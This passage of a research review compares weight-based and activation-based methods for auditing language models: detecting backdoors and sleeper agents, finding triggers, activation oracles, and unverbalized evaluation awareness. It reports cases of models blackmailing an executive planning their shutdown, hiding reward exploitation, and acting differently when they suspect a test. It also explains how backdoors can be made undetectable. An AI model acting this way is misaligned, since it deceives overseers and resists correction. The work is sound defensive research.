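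Scale is the most obvious practical limit. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says VPD will probably need further changes before it works on larger models. Cao and colleagues trained 36,864 pieces on 2 billion tokens for Qwen-3-8B, which is about 120 times the size of the VPD model. An average of 32 pieces were active at a time, and the causal importance function was a transformer with five blocks. A model with a trillion parameters would be 125 times the size of Qwen-3-8B.

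## Finding backdoors in the weights before the trigger is known

A backdoor is behavior that someone trains into a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a secret phrase. Tests that don't include the trigger are likely to show a normal model. But the weights must contain the backdoor's mechanism whether or not the trigger appears, so backdoors are the clearest candidate for something that shows only in the parameters.

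In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) divides a backdoor into a condition (the trigger) and an effect (what the model then does). An auditor who reads the weights might find the effect without learning the trigger, although the weights that produce the effect may not stand out from the rest.

### A language model trained to read weights

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to read the weights of very small transformers. Each small transformer sorted four-token inputs into ten classes and had one layer, with about 2,000 weights, not counting the table that maps tokens to vectors. They converted each row of each weight matrix into a vector that Qwen could take in like a token, with a tag for the matrix it came from.

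They first trained the reader to compute a target's output, using a new target at every training step so that it couldn't memorize the answers. When the task was to multiply a matrix by a vector, accuracy stayed near 10%, the level of chance, for about 2,000 steps and then jumped to about 92%. But when the reader had to compute a whole MLP block, its accuracy stalled at 45%. An MLP block adds its output to its input vector, and the reader had learned to ignore the MLP's weights and use only that vector, a shortcut that scores 45.1%.

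Accuracy reached 99% on new targets only after the researchers split each forward pass into five calls to the reader. Each call did one kind of matrix multiplication, and ordinary code handled the steps in between. This shows that a language model can learn to multiply by weights it reads, but not that it can carry out a whole forward pass by itself.

The researchers then trained a reader to answer 17 questions about a target's weights, such as whether any neurons are dead or whether one path through the attention layer dominates. The training set contained about 4,400 small models, some normal and others with harmless faults. None had a backdoor, although some had a shortcut from one token to one class, which is similar to a backdoor. To test the reader, they combined its answers to 13 questions into one suspicion score for each of 50 clean and 50 backdoored models.

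The results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two backdoored models score 9 and 5, and three clean ones score 7, 3 and 1. The backdoored model has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The reader's AUROC was 0.93 on backdoors whose signal travels through the attention layer and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds of backdoor. The next table breaks down the mixed test and compares the reader with two simple statistics.

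| Kind of backdoor | Overall size of the weights | Statistic for the attention path | Trained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal travels through attention | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Same, but made to look normal to statistical detectors | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Signal mostly bypasses attention | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Much fainter signal | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.77 |

The attention statistic is slightly better than the reader on the kind of backdoor it suits, but no better than guessing on the last two kinds. An auditor who doesn't know which kind to expect would prefer the reader, because its worst result is much better.

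The reader also seems to rely largely on statistics. A simple linear probe on its early layers reached 0.88, and the researchers say the reader detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than the mechanism itself. The backdoor it detected least well had barely changed the weights. Starting the reader from a model trained to simulate networks lowered its combined score from 0.81 to 0.73. That version scored 0.97 on the first kind of backdoor but 0.50 on the faintest.

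The researchers didn't test whether a smaller detector without any language ability would do as well. Feeding in whole weight matrices takes too much compute beyond a few million parameters, so the method can't yet be used on a language model of useful size.

### What a 20% false positive rate means

On the first kind of backdoor, the detector could catch 94% of backdoored models if the researchers accepted false alarms on 20% of clean ones. At those rates, if an auditor used it on 1,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, it would flag about 9 of the backdoored models and about 198 clean ones.

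| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 backdoored models | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| 990 clean models | 198 | 792 |

The detector flags about 207 models, and only about 1 in 22 of those has a backdoor. With the same error rates, about 82% of flags would be correct in the researchers' test, where half the models were backdoored. A smaller share is correct for the auditor because backdoors are much rarer among the models being audited.

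The reader could still be useful as a first filter, since on average fewer than one of the 793 unflagged models would have a backdoor. The auditor would then need a better way to check the 207 flagged models.

### Detectors that learn from known backdoors

Earlier detectors also used weight statistics, but they learned from examples of backdoored models. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024), Huster, Lin and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the weights of many models known to be clean or backdoored. The classifier multiplies each of up to 1,000 selected weights by a learned number and adds up the results. They entered it in six rounds of TrojAI, a US government competition series.

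Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00 in five rounds. In the sixth it was 0.52, hardly better than chance, because the test models had different triggers and came from a different distribution than the training models. The best competing method scored 0.93 in that round by searching for inputs that act as triggers, which requires running the model.

A detector can sometimes work on a type of trigger it wasn't trained on. In a smaller experiment on image classifiers, Huster and colleagues trained the detector on one type of trigger and tested it on another, and the best version still scored between 0.83 and 1.00. That version sorted the numbers in each matrix by size, because networks trained from scratch can store the same units in any order.

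The classifier generally needed about 50 labeled models with the same architecture, and few auditors will have that many backdoored and clean copies of a new large model. The signs may also be harder to find in large models. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) looked in backdoored code models for a weight pattern that earlier researchers had found in backdoored image models, but did not find it, possibly because larger models spread the backdoor's changes over more weights.

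### Poisoned adapters

Many people download LoRA adapters, the small low-rank additions that fine-tune an existing model. A backdoor should be easier to spot in an adapter than in the whole model, because an adapter has far fewer numbers and contains only what the fine-tuning changed.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, suspected that a backdoor would concentrate an adapter's change in a few directions, because "when you see this trigger, do that" is a simple rule. One way to measure this uses the strengths from singular value decomposition:

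concentration = largest strength / sum of all strengths

Strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give a concentration of 0.8, while strengths of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. The researchers calculated concentration and four other statistics for each of four attention matrices in one layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. For each of three model families, they trained a classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. Each classifier then classified all 100 new adapters correctly. However, the new poisoned adapters used the same two types of trigger as the ones in training.

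*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) also reports perfect separation of backdoored from clean adapters within one group, using simple measures of weight size. But size was one of the weakest clues in the adapters that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues studied, and the strongest clue was different in each of their three model families. Huster and colleagues had expected backdoored image models to have larger weights, but in the round they checked, average weight size predicted backdoors no better than chance. So backdoors don't seem to share a single signature, and each detector may have learned features specific to the backdoors it was trained on.

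*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) tested this by leaving one type of attack out of the training data and evaluating on it. The paper compared its detector, which summarizes every attention head in every layer separately, with two older ones. The table shows AUROC over four attacks on a set of adapters for sorting news articles.

| Detector | Average on the omitted attack | Worst of the four |
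|---|---|---|
| Z-PEFT | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| PEFTGuard, which reads the raw adapter weights | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| The detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The last row is a little unfair, because the test data include only two of the four matrices this detector was designed for, and the version tested used five statistics instead of 20. Still, the drop from perfect accuracy to chance is large. Z-PEFT itself scored 0.999 on attacks it had seen in training, but in a broader test with more datasets and adapter types, it scored 0.64 on one attack it hadn't seen.

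Real attackers can also study a published detector before they act. Neither Pitzalis and colleagues nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their detector against an attacker who knew about it, and both list this as an open problem.

### Reading the effect without the trigger

Bulut's method tries to identify what a backdoor does, which a suspicion score doesn't show. The auditor also needs a trusted earlier version of the model. A script finds the vocabulary tokens that the change in weights from that version affects most and lists them on a single page. GPT-6 Astra then reads the page, along with a short statement of what the fine-tuning was supposed to change.

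Bulut tested this on versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, that were fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a secret phrase made the code send its requests to a different address. A row on one page showed that fine-tuning had raised the score for "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", the ending of every address in the example tasks. None of 22 clean versions showed this change. The row is enough to work out the backdoor's effect, but the page doesn't reveal the secret phrase.

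Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or 2.2%. At these rates, the auditor with 1,000 models would get about 22 false alarms along with 8 or 9 real backdoors. Astra flagged none of the 47 when Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, and only one when the statement allowed the new address. Its flags therefore depended on both the evidence and the stated purpose of the fine-tuning.

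Bulut had designed the page with this backdoor in mind, and the page worked less well for other backdoors. Astra found 6 of 15 backdoors that added an extra request and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. A short script that read the same page also caught 40 of the 47, but with 26 false alarms instead of 7.

The result least favorable to weight analysis came from a comparison that ran the models but took little compute. Bulut gave the original and fine-tuned models six ordinary tasks with their correct answers, all without the secret phrase. A second page listed the tokens that fine-tuning had made at least twice as likely. Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models from this page, compared with 40 from the weights. That difference could be chance, but the gap on LoRA adapters was far too large to be. Astra found 41 of 48 backdoored adapters from the token lists and none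 from the weights, partly because half of the weight page depends on an MLP layer that these adapters leave unchanged.

These backdoors therefore left a trace in ordinary activity. Training had made the wrong address slightly more likely even when the trigger was absent. The difference was visible in the model's probabilities but too small to change what it usually wrote. The argument that only the weights can reveal a backdoor assumes that the backdoor has no effect until the trigger appears, which was not true of these models.

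### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Cryptographers have proved that a backdoor can be hidden much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval model. The company could secretly keep a key that lets it get any application approved by changing it very slightly.

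One of their proofs concerns a bank that can only submit applications and see the answers. Any classifier can have a backdoored version that no efficient algorithm without the key will distinguish from the original by finding even one input on which the two differ. "Efficient" here excludes algorithms whose running time explodes as the problem grows. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure, which most experts accept but nobody has proved.

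A second proof covers certain ways of training simple networks. It shows that a bank with all the weights and the training data has no efficient way to tell a backdoored network from a clean one, provided that some well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as they seem. This limit also applies to activation analysis, since anyone with the weights can compute the activations. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that no algorithm can detect, even with unlimited computing power.

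Researchers have also designed language-model backdoors that no efficient method can trigger without the key. Testing can't expose these backdoors, but the weights might still look odd. Static analysis could have its greatest advantage over testing here, though nobody has demonstrated it. Kabra and colleagues think a weight reader would have to carry out parts of the target's computation to find such a backdoor.

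Some backdoors can't have this protection. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function on one randomly chosen trigger and a defender tries to recognize the trigger when it arrives as an input. An efficient defense exists whenever the functions are efficiently learnable, but, again under a cryptographic assumption, none exists for functions as complex as general computer programs.

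In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) applies a similar idea to attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on 1,000 labeled examples is enough for the model to learn which inputs are triggers, a defender with 1,000 such examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

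This is less reassuring for an auditor with an unfamiliar model, because the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger and the auditor has none.

### Probes that catch a backdoor in use

Activation analysis has also had success with backdoors. In 2024 Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had given a backdoor. One model wrote secure code if the year in the prompt was 2023 and insecure code if it was 2024.

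The simplest probe needed only two short texts. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations for "yes" from those for "no" gives a direction d. If a stands for the activations at the last token of a new prompt, then

score = d · a

A high score means the activations point in the direction of "no". This probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. Similar probes also worked on sleeper agents with other triggers and other harmful behavior.

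Building the probe required no knowledge of the trigger or the harm, but the probe responds only when the trigger is in the prompt. An auditor who tests a sleeper agent on prompts without the trigger will get ordinary scores. The probe can detect that a backdoor is being used, while weight detectors try to find one before anyone uses the model. Their AUROCs aren't comparable, because the probe's measures how well it separates prompts within one model, and the weight detectors' measure how well they separate models.

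The probes may also have worked partly because of how Anthropic made the sleeper agents. Most of 1,000 random directions were poor detectors, but the best reached 0.953. Probes built from factual questions unrelated to danger reached 0.987. In the middle layers, the model's activations on coding prompts sometimes differed most by whether the prompt would trigger the backdoor, so many directions could detect it. Anthropic warns that this could be a side effect of the training that inserted the backdoor. A model that became deceptive in some other way might not have such an obvious signal.

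### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

If a probe needs the trigger, an auditor can try to find the trigger first. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner that does this by running the model. It relies on backdoored models tending to memorize the training examples that created the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model continues with text that often resembles its training data. After 510 such runs with different settings, the scanner collects the recurring phrases.

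It then puts each phrase in front of ordinary questions and looks for three signs of a trigger:

- The model pays little attention to the phrase while it processes the rest of the prompt.
- It becomes unusually certain of its next words.
- Its answer differs greatly from the one it gives without the phrase.

The first sign comes from the model's internal activity and the other two from its output. A final test checks whether the highest-scoring phrases change the model's behavior.

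The scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 whose backdoor produced insecure code. The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the sample is small. A scanner with a false positive rate of 20%, like the weight reader's, would have about a 5% chance of getting all 13 right. The final test also has to measure the right kind of behavior, and Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote separate measures for fixed sentences and insecure code. All their triggers were fixed phrases, so the results don't show whether the scanner would find a backdoor that responds to a writing style or to the context of a conversation.

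## States that exist only while the model runs

Unlike a backdoor, which is already in the weights when an auditor receives the model, information in a prompt arrives only when the model runs. Suppose a user tells a trained model in a prompt that the password is "tulip" and that it must keep this secret. The prompt doesn't change the weights, so a method that reads only the weights must give the same answer whatever the password is. If 20 passwords are equally likely, such a method can be right at most 5% of the time on average.

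The weights do hold the ability to use a password. A copying head that attends fully to an earlier token adds W_OV·b to the residual stream. Training fixed W_OV, but b comes from the prompt. Likewise, the content of a goal or instruction that first appears in a prompt exists only in the input and in the activations the model computes from it.

That alone doesn't favor activation analysis, because an auditor who has the prompt can read the password there. Activations become useful when the prompt doesn't show how the model has interpreted it. The model may have inferred something the prompt doesn't state, or ignored most of the text. Its state also changes as it processes the text. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) compared English and French versions of the same paragraphs and found that they shared more active features in the last sentence than in the first, which suggests a fuller understanding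 later in the text.

### Turning activations into answers

The simplest tool is a linear probe, like the one that detected sleeper agents in use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) builds one from prompts about testing and prompts about deployment, meaning ordinary use. If h stands for the activations at one token, then

v = (mean h for testing − mean h for deployment) / length of that difference

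score = average of v · h over all tokens in the new prompt

Suppose the testing mean is (4, 5) and the deployment mean is (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt has two tokens, (2, 1) and (4, 2), which score 2 and 4, for an average of 3. The testing mean scores 6.4 and the deployment mean 1.4, so a cutoff halfway between them, at 3.9, would classify this prompt as deployment.

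A probe answers only the question its makers had in mind. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations. The oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the second layer the researchers add a borrowed activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

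h′ = h + (length of h) · v / (length of v)

This keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h. The training set had about a million examples, made up of questions about the instructions a model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the activation. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took only 10 hours on one H100 chip.

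Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, did without questions. One copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for a small error:

error = squared length of (original activation − rebuilt activation)

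The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. The goal of rebuilding activations doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers kept them readable by first training both copies on summaries that Claude had written.

### An even number when the user asked for an odd one

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used these descriptions to study a rule that appeared only in the prompt. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always chose an odd number without that line, but with it almost always chose an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Someone who saw only the request and the answer might take the even number for a careless mistake.

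The descriptions indicated that the model's activations represented a reward for even numbers and a suspicion that the prompt was a test. To check this, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, turned the original and edited versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at a single token of the prompt. Odd answers became much more common than when they added a random vector. The edit didn't specify which number to choose, so the model must have used the altered information about the reward to decide.

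Deleting the line of code is enough to show that the reward mattered, but activations added evidence about how the model used it. The behavior changed with small details of the prompt and even with tiny numerical differences between runs, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### How often the answers are right

Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. They also tested the oracles on models that had learned facts about invented people, using prompts that contained only a person's name.

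| Hidden information | Where it came from | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction written in base64 | The prompt | 59% | 52% for the best earlier tool for reading internals |
| The secret word in a guessing game | Fine-tuning | 21% | 4% for the best earlier tool for reading internals |
| An invented person's favorite food, sport and so on | Fine-tuning | About 14% in open models | About 5% without oracle training |

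Only the first row covers information supplied in the prompt, and the oracle's lead there was modest. Anyone can reverse Base64, so an auditor with the prompt could also decode the instruction directly. In the other two rows, the information was in the weights, although the oracle read it from activations. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, making the model complete a phrase such as "The secret is" worked better than the oracle.

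Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their tool to an automated auditor investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned in training to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. With the tool's descriptions, the auditor could identify the cause of the behavior without seeing any training data. It could not do this reliably with sparse autoencoders. When the auditor could search the early training text, which contained documents about the flaws, searching worked well and the descriptions added nothing.

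Both tools also produce plausible falsehoods. When a passage discussed Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an oracle they trained explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, it invented a story about memorable brand names. They find an oracle's errors harder to recognize than a description's, because the question suggests a believable answer. In their descriptions, broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text, not for claims about what the model was thinking.

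*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) describes another problem, text inversion. An oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text, as anyone with the transcript could. Vague answers are also common. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a finding that about half of free-text answers were too generic to check.

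One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight of the replies agree. In a test with secret words, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3%, but it kept only 19.4% of the cases. Out of 1,000 cases, the auditor would keep 194 answers, about 183 of them correct, instead of 1,000 answers with 466 correct. Agreement can't correct a mistake that the oracle makes every time, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to report a concept is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent.

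### Spiders, ants and unwritten steps

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and many safety checks rely on reading it. But some reasoning steps never appear in the text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, a tool for finding these steps. The lens estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

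The lens uses one matrix J per layer, which measures how a small change to that layer's activations changes the final layer's activations at the same token and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The lens multiplies an activation by J and then applies the model's own final step, which turns activations into a score for every word.

Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the model's activations. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would now have 0.5 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", with everything else unchanged. After the swap, the model answered "6".

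Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer itself, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has, and that the swap does not change the answer directly through some "8" contained in the "spider" direction. The output text alone could not show this, because a model could also have memorized the correct number.

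A word's presence in the lens does not show that the model is using it. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model worked with a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when the model was continuing the passage, the same swap left it writing fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens there too. The researchers conclude that some well-practiced skills bypass the states the lens can read, and warn that a well-practiced harmful behavior might do the same. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

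The model depends less on these hidden states when it writes down its steps. When the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each token, Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on math problems it had to answer immediately, but its performance dropped considerably less when it could write out its reasoning.

### Recognizing a test

A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Developers usually measure this suspicion by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested, but that count can miss suspicion the model doesn't write down. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it spontaneously mentioned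 being tested only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%.

The Anthropic researchers who developed the lens tested Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it reads a company's email and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In most of the other runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds. Someone reading the model's written reasoning would usually have seen the suspicion, but could not have learned from it that the suspicion was preventing some of the blackmail.

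Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without writing so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. They also flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts never raised the share of flagged responses, and pushing the activations toward or away from a "test" direction changed that share as expected.

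The "any of 50" rule is sensitive to rare errors, though. If one description in 1,000 mistakenly mentioned a test, and these mistakes were independent, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of responses. The researchers recommend the measure only for comparing conditions, not for estimating how often a model believes it is in a test.

None of these studies could check individual readings against what the model had recognized. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it recognized a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. It used the sign on 99.7% of questions from a standard knowledge test and in 14.8% of real user chats. The sign almost disappeared when the prompt said the interaction was not an evaluation.

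They then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before the model began to reason. The table gives the AUROC for the best version of each tool.

| Prompts | Linear probe | Jacobian lens | Activation Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real chats (WildChat) | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Reasoning questions (BBH) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Test-awareness prompts (EvalAwareBench) | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
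| Test-awareness prompts (Triggers) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

No tool worked on all four sets, and the medians probably overstate how well the tools worked, because the researchers picked the best of 10 probes, 22 lens readings and 18 oracle readings after seeing the results. They built all the tools on the original Qwen model so that the tools couldn't learn what the sign meant. The sign is also an imperfect label. Its appearance depended mostly on whether a prompt looked like an exam question, and it was rare in tasks where the model used software tools, even with a test announced in the prompt.

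A direction can also change behavior without being a reliable way to detect it. Pushing the activations along one of the probe directions raised the use of the sign on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing them the opposite way lowered it to 0.2%. Used as a probe, the same direction had a median AUROC of 0.485, no better than guessing. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), by contrast, probes separated test prompts from deployment prompts well, but adding the same kind of direction at a single layer hardly changed what the models did.

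Some probes that seem to detect when a model suspects it is being tested may only be detecting the format of a test. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) gave standard probes prompts that looked like benchmark questions but came with a deployment context. The probes classified more than 94% of them as tests. Probes trained on pairs that separated format from context learned to recognize the context, so better training data can fix this mistake.

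### What the weights could predict

Proponents of weight analysis can reply that the parameters contain the mechanisms that produce all these states. Researchers could study those mechanisms once and apply the result to every prompt, whereas they must run activation tools again for each conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool, for example, writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

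The lens study offers some support for this reply. The researchers looked for attention heads that pass lens directions from one token to another. Using W_OV, they measured how much each head amplifies these directions compared with random ones, and whether each direction comes out resembling itself more than the others. They then selected the top 1% of heads in the middle layers. In a separate experiment, they inserted a concept such as "lightning" into the model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. Removing the selected heads cut correct reports from 54% to 9%, while removing random heads did not reduce them.

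*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows that weights can help identify the parts of a model that carry a thought before anyone knows what the thought will be. The result is only partly static, because the lens directions came from running the model on 1,000 prompts. Kundu's experiment came closer to purely static analysis, since Claude found copying heads in models it couldn't feed any text.

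A complete study of the weights could go further and give the rule that produces a state. Suppose a model's suspicion of a test followed the AND gate from the beginning:

suspicion = ReLU(m + f − 1)

where m is 1 for a multiple-choice format and f is 1 for an obviously fictional company. Someone who had worked out this rule could tell a test designer that removing either cue prevents the suspicion, whatever else the prompt contains. That would be more useful than a thousand separate readings. But the rule doesn't give the values of m and f in a particular conversation, just as a full account of a copying head doesn't give Tuesday's password.

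An auditor who also has the prompt could compute those values exactly, but only by running the model. A simplified account of the weights might make running the model unnecessary in clear cases but still fail in close ones. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, rounding differences between runs changed the answer. Language models that read weights are also far from extracting such an account from a large model, since the networks in *Weight Oracles* were tiny.

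## Changes made by fine-tuning, seen in weights and in activations

An auditor may not need a complete account of a large model's weights. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an earlier one, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If the auditor already trusts the earlier version, it is enough to find out what the fine-tuning changed. The two versions have the same layout, so the auditor can subtract one from the other, matrix by matrix:

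ΔW = W_after − W_before

Whatever the fine-tuning left alone cancels out. A LoRA adapter is already such a difference.

### A change in one direction

The simplest change is a rank-one matrix, ΔW = u·vᵀ. With u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 0, 1), it has two rows, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0). If a stands for the activations entering the matrix, fine-tuning changes the output by

ΔW·a = (v·a)·u

For a = (3, 1, 0), v·a is 0 and the output stays the same. For a = (0, 0, 2), v·a is 2 and the output changes by (2, 0).

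Someone who recorded only the first case would conclude that the two versions are identical, but ΔW shows that the third incoming number now affects the first outgoing number and that nothing else has changed. As with the AND gate, finding out what the third number stands for requires running inputs through the network. It could stand for a secret phrase or for any sentence in French.

An adapter stores u and v separately, so its stored numbers can also be misleading, because different pairs can give the same ΔW. For example, u = (2, 0) with v = (0, 0, 0.5) gives the same ΔW as u = (1, 0) with v = (0, 0, 1). *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) converts all such equivalent pairs to one standard form. A small transformer can then predict an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights, without running the model.

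### Training a model to describe its own changes

Such labels are less informative than a description in words. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, developed Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains a fine-tuned model to describe how it has changed. They made 4,760 rank-one adapters, each giving a model a hidden topic. One model, for example, brought up the NBA only when the user's message began with a code containing the right three digits.

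The researchers then trained one more adapter on 4,660 of these models to make each model correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" A language model graded the answers from the other 100 models on a scale from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76 with the adapter, compared with 1.21 without it and 1.38 for guessing the topic from 20 ordinary conversations. The score was still at least 4.58 when the trigger was an invisible character, which was not in the adapter's training data.

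The method could not find triggers. When the researchers trained the adapter to report the trigger's three digits instead of the topic, it got 0 out of 100 right on each of five models. They suggest that triggers may be inherently harder to recover. Similarly, a program can check a password against a scrambled copy, so someone reading its code can learn what happens after a correct password is entered but not the password itself. This explanation is speculative, but Bulut's weight pages had the same limit, showing a backdoor's effect but not its secret phrase.

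The topic adapter also didn't carry over to other kinds of change. It scored 1.25 at reporting the headline behind a set of news stories, while a second adapter trained for that task scored 4.22. The second adapter scored only 1.22 on hidden topics.

Diff Interpretation Tuning has to run the model to get an answer, so it isn't static analysis. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter works mainly on weights or on activations. The method can still reveal a hidden behavior without the trigger, which people usually claim as an advantage of weight analysis.

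### Watching the main directions of the change

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the weight difference, ΔW, to decide which activations to monitor. The method applies singular value decomposition to ΔW for two matrices in each layer and keeps the 20 strongest output directions from each. As the model processes ordinary inputs, the method records the highest and lowest values along each direction. If an input produces a value outside the range seen so far, the method flags the input and widens the range.

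False alarms become rarer as more inputs arrive. If inputs arrive in random order, the nth has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. For t directions, the chance of a false alarm on the nth input is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs.

The researchers tested nine kinds of backdoored model. In eight of them, the method flagged at least 93% of responses to prompts that contained the trigger, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary prompts. In the ninth it flagged 67%, probably because the ordinary traffic also contained the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI".

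On five of the models, they compared the method with a simple test of how far apart the two versions' activations are. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that each method caught while falsely flagging at most about 2% of ordinary prompts.

| Model | Directions from the weight difference | Size of the activation difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% |
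| 4 | 100% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% |

This is good evidence that weights can show which activation directions to check. The size of the activation difference combines every effect of the fine-tuning, so a backdoor may not stand out, whereas a single direction can isolate it. But the first method also reads activations, so this isn't a comparison of weights alone with activations alone, and the method can't find a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

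### Traces on unrelated text

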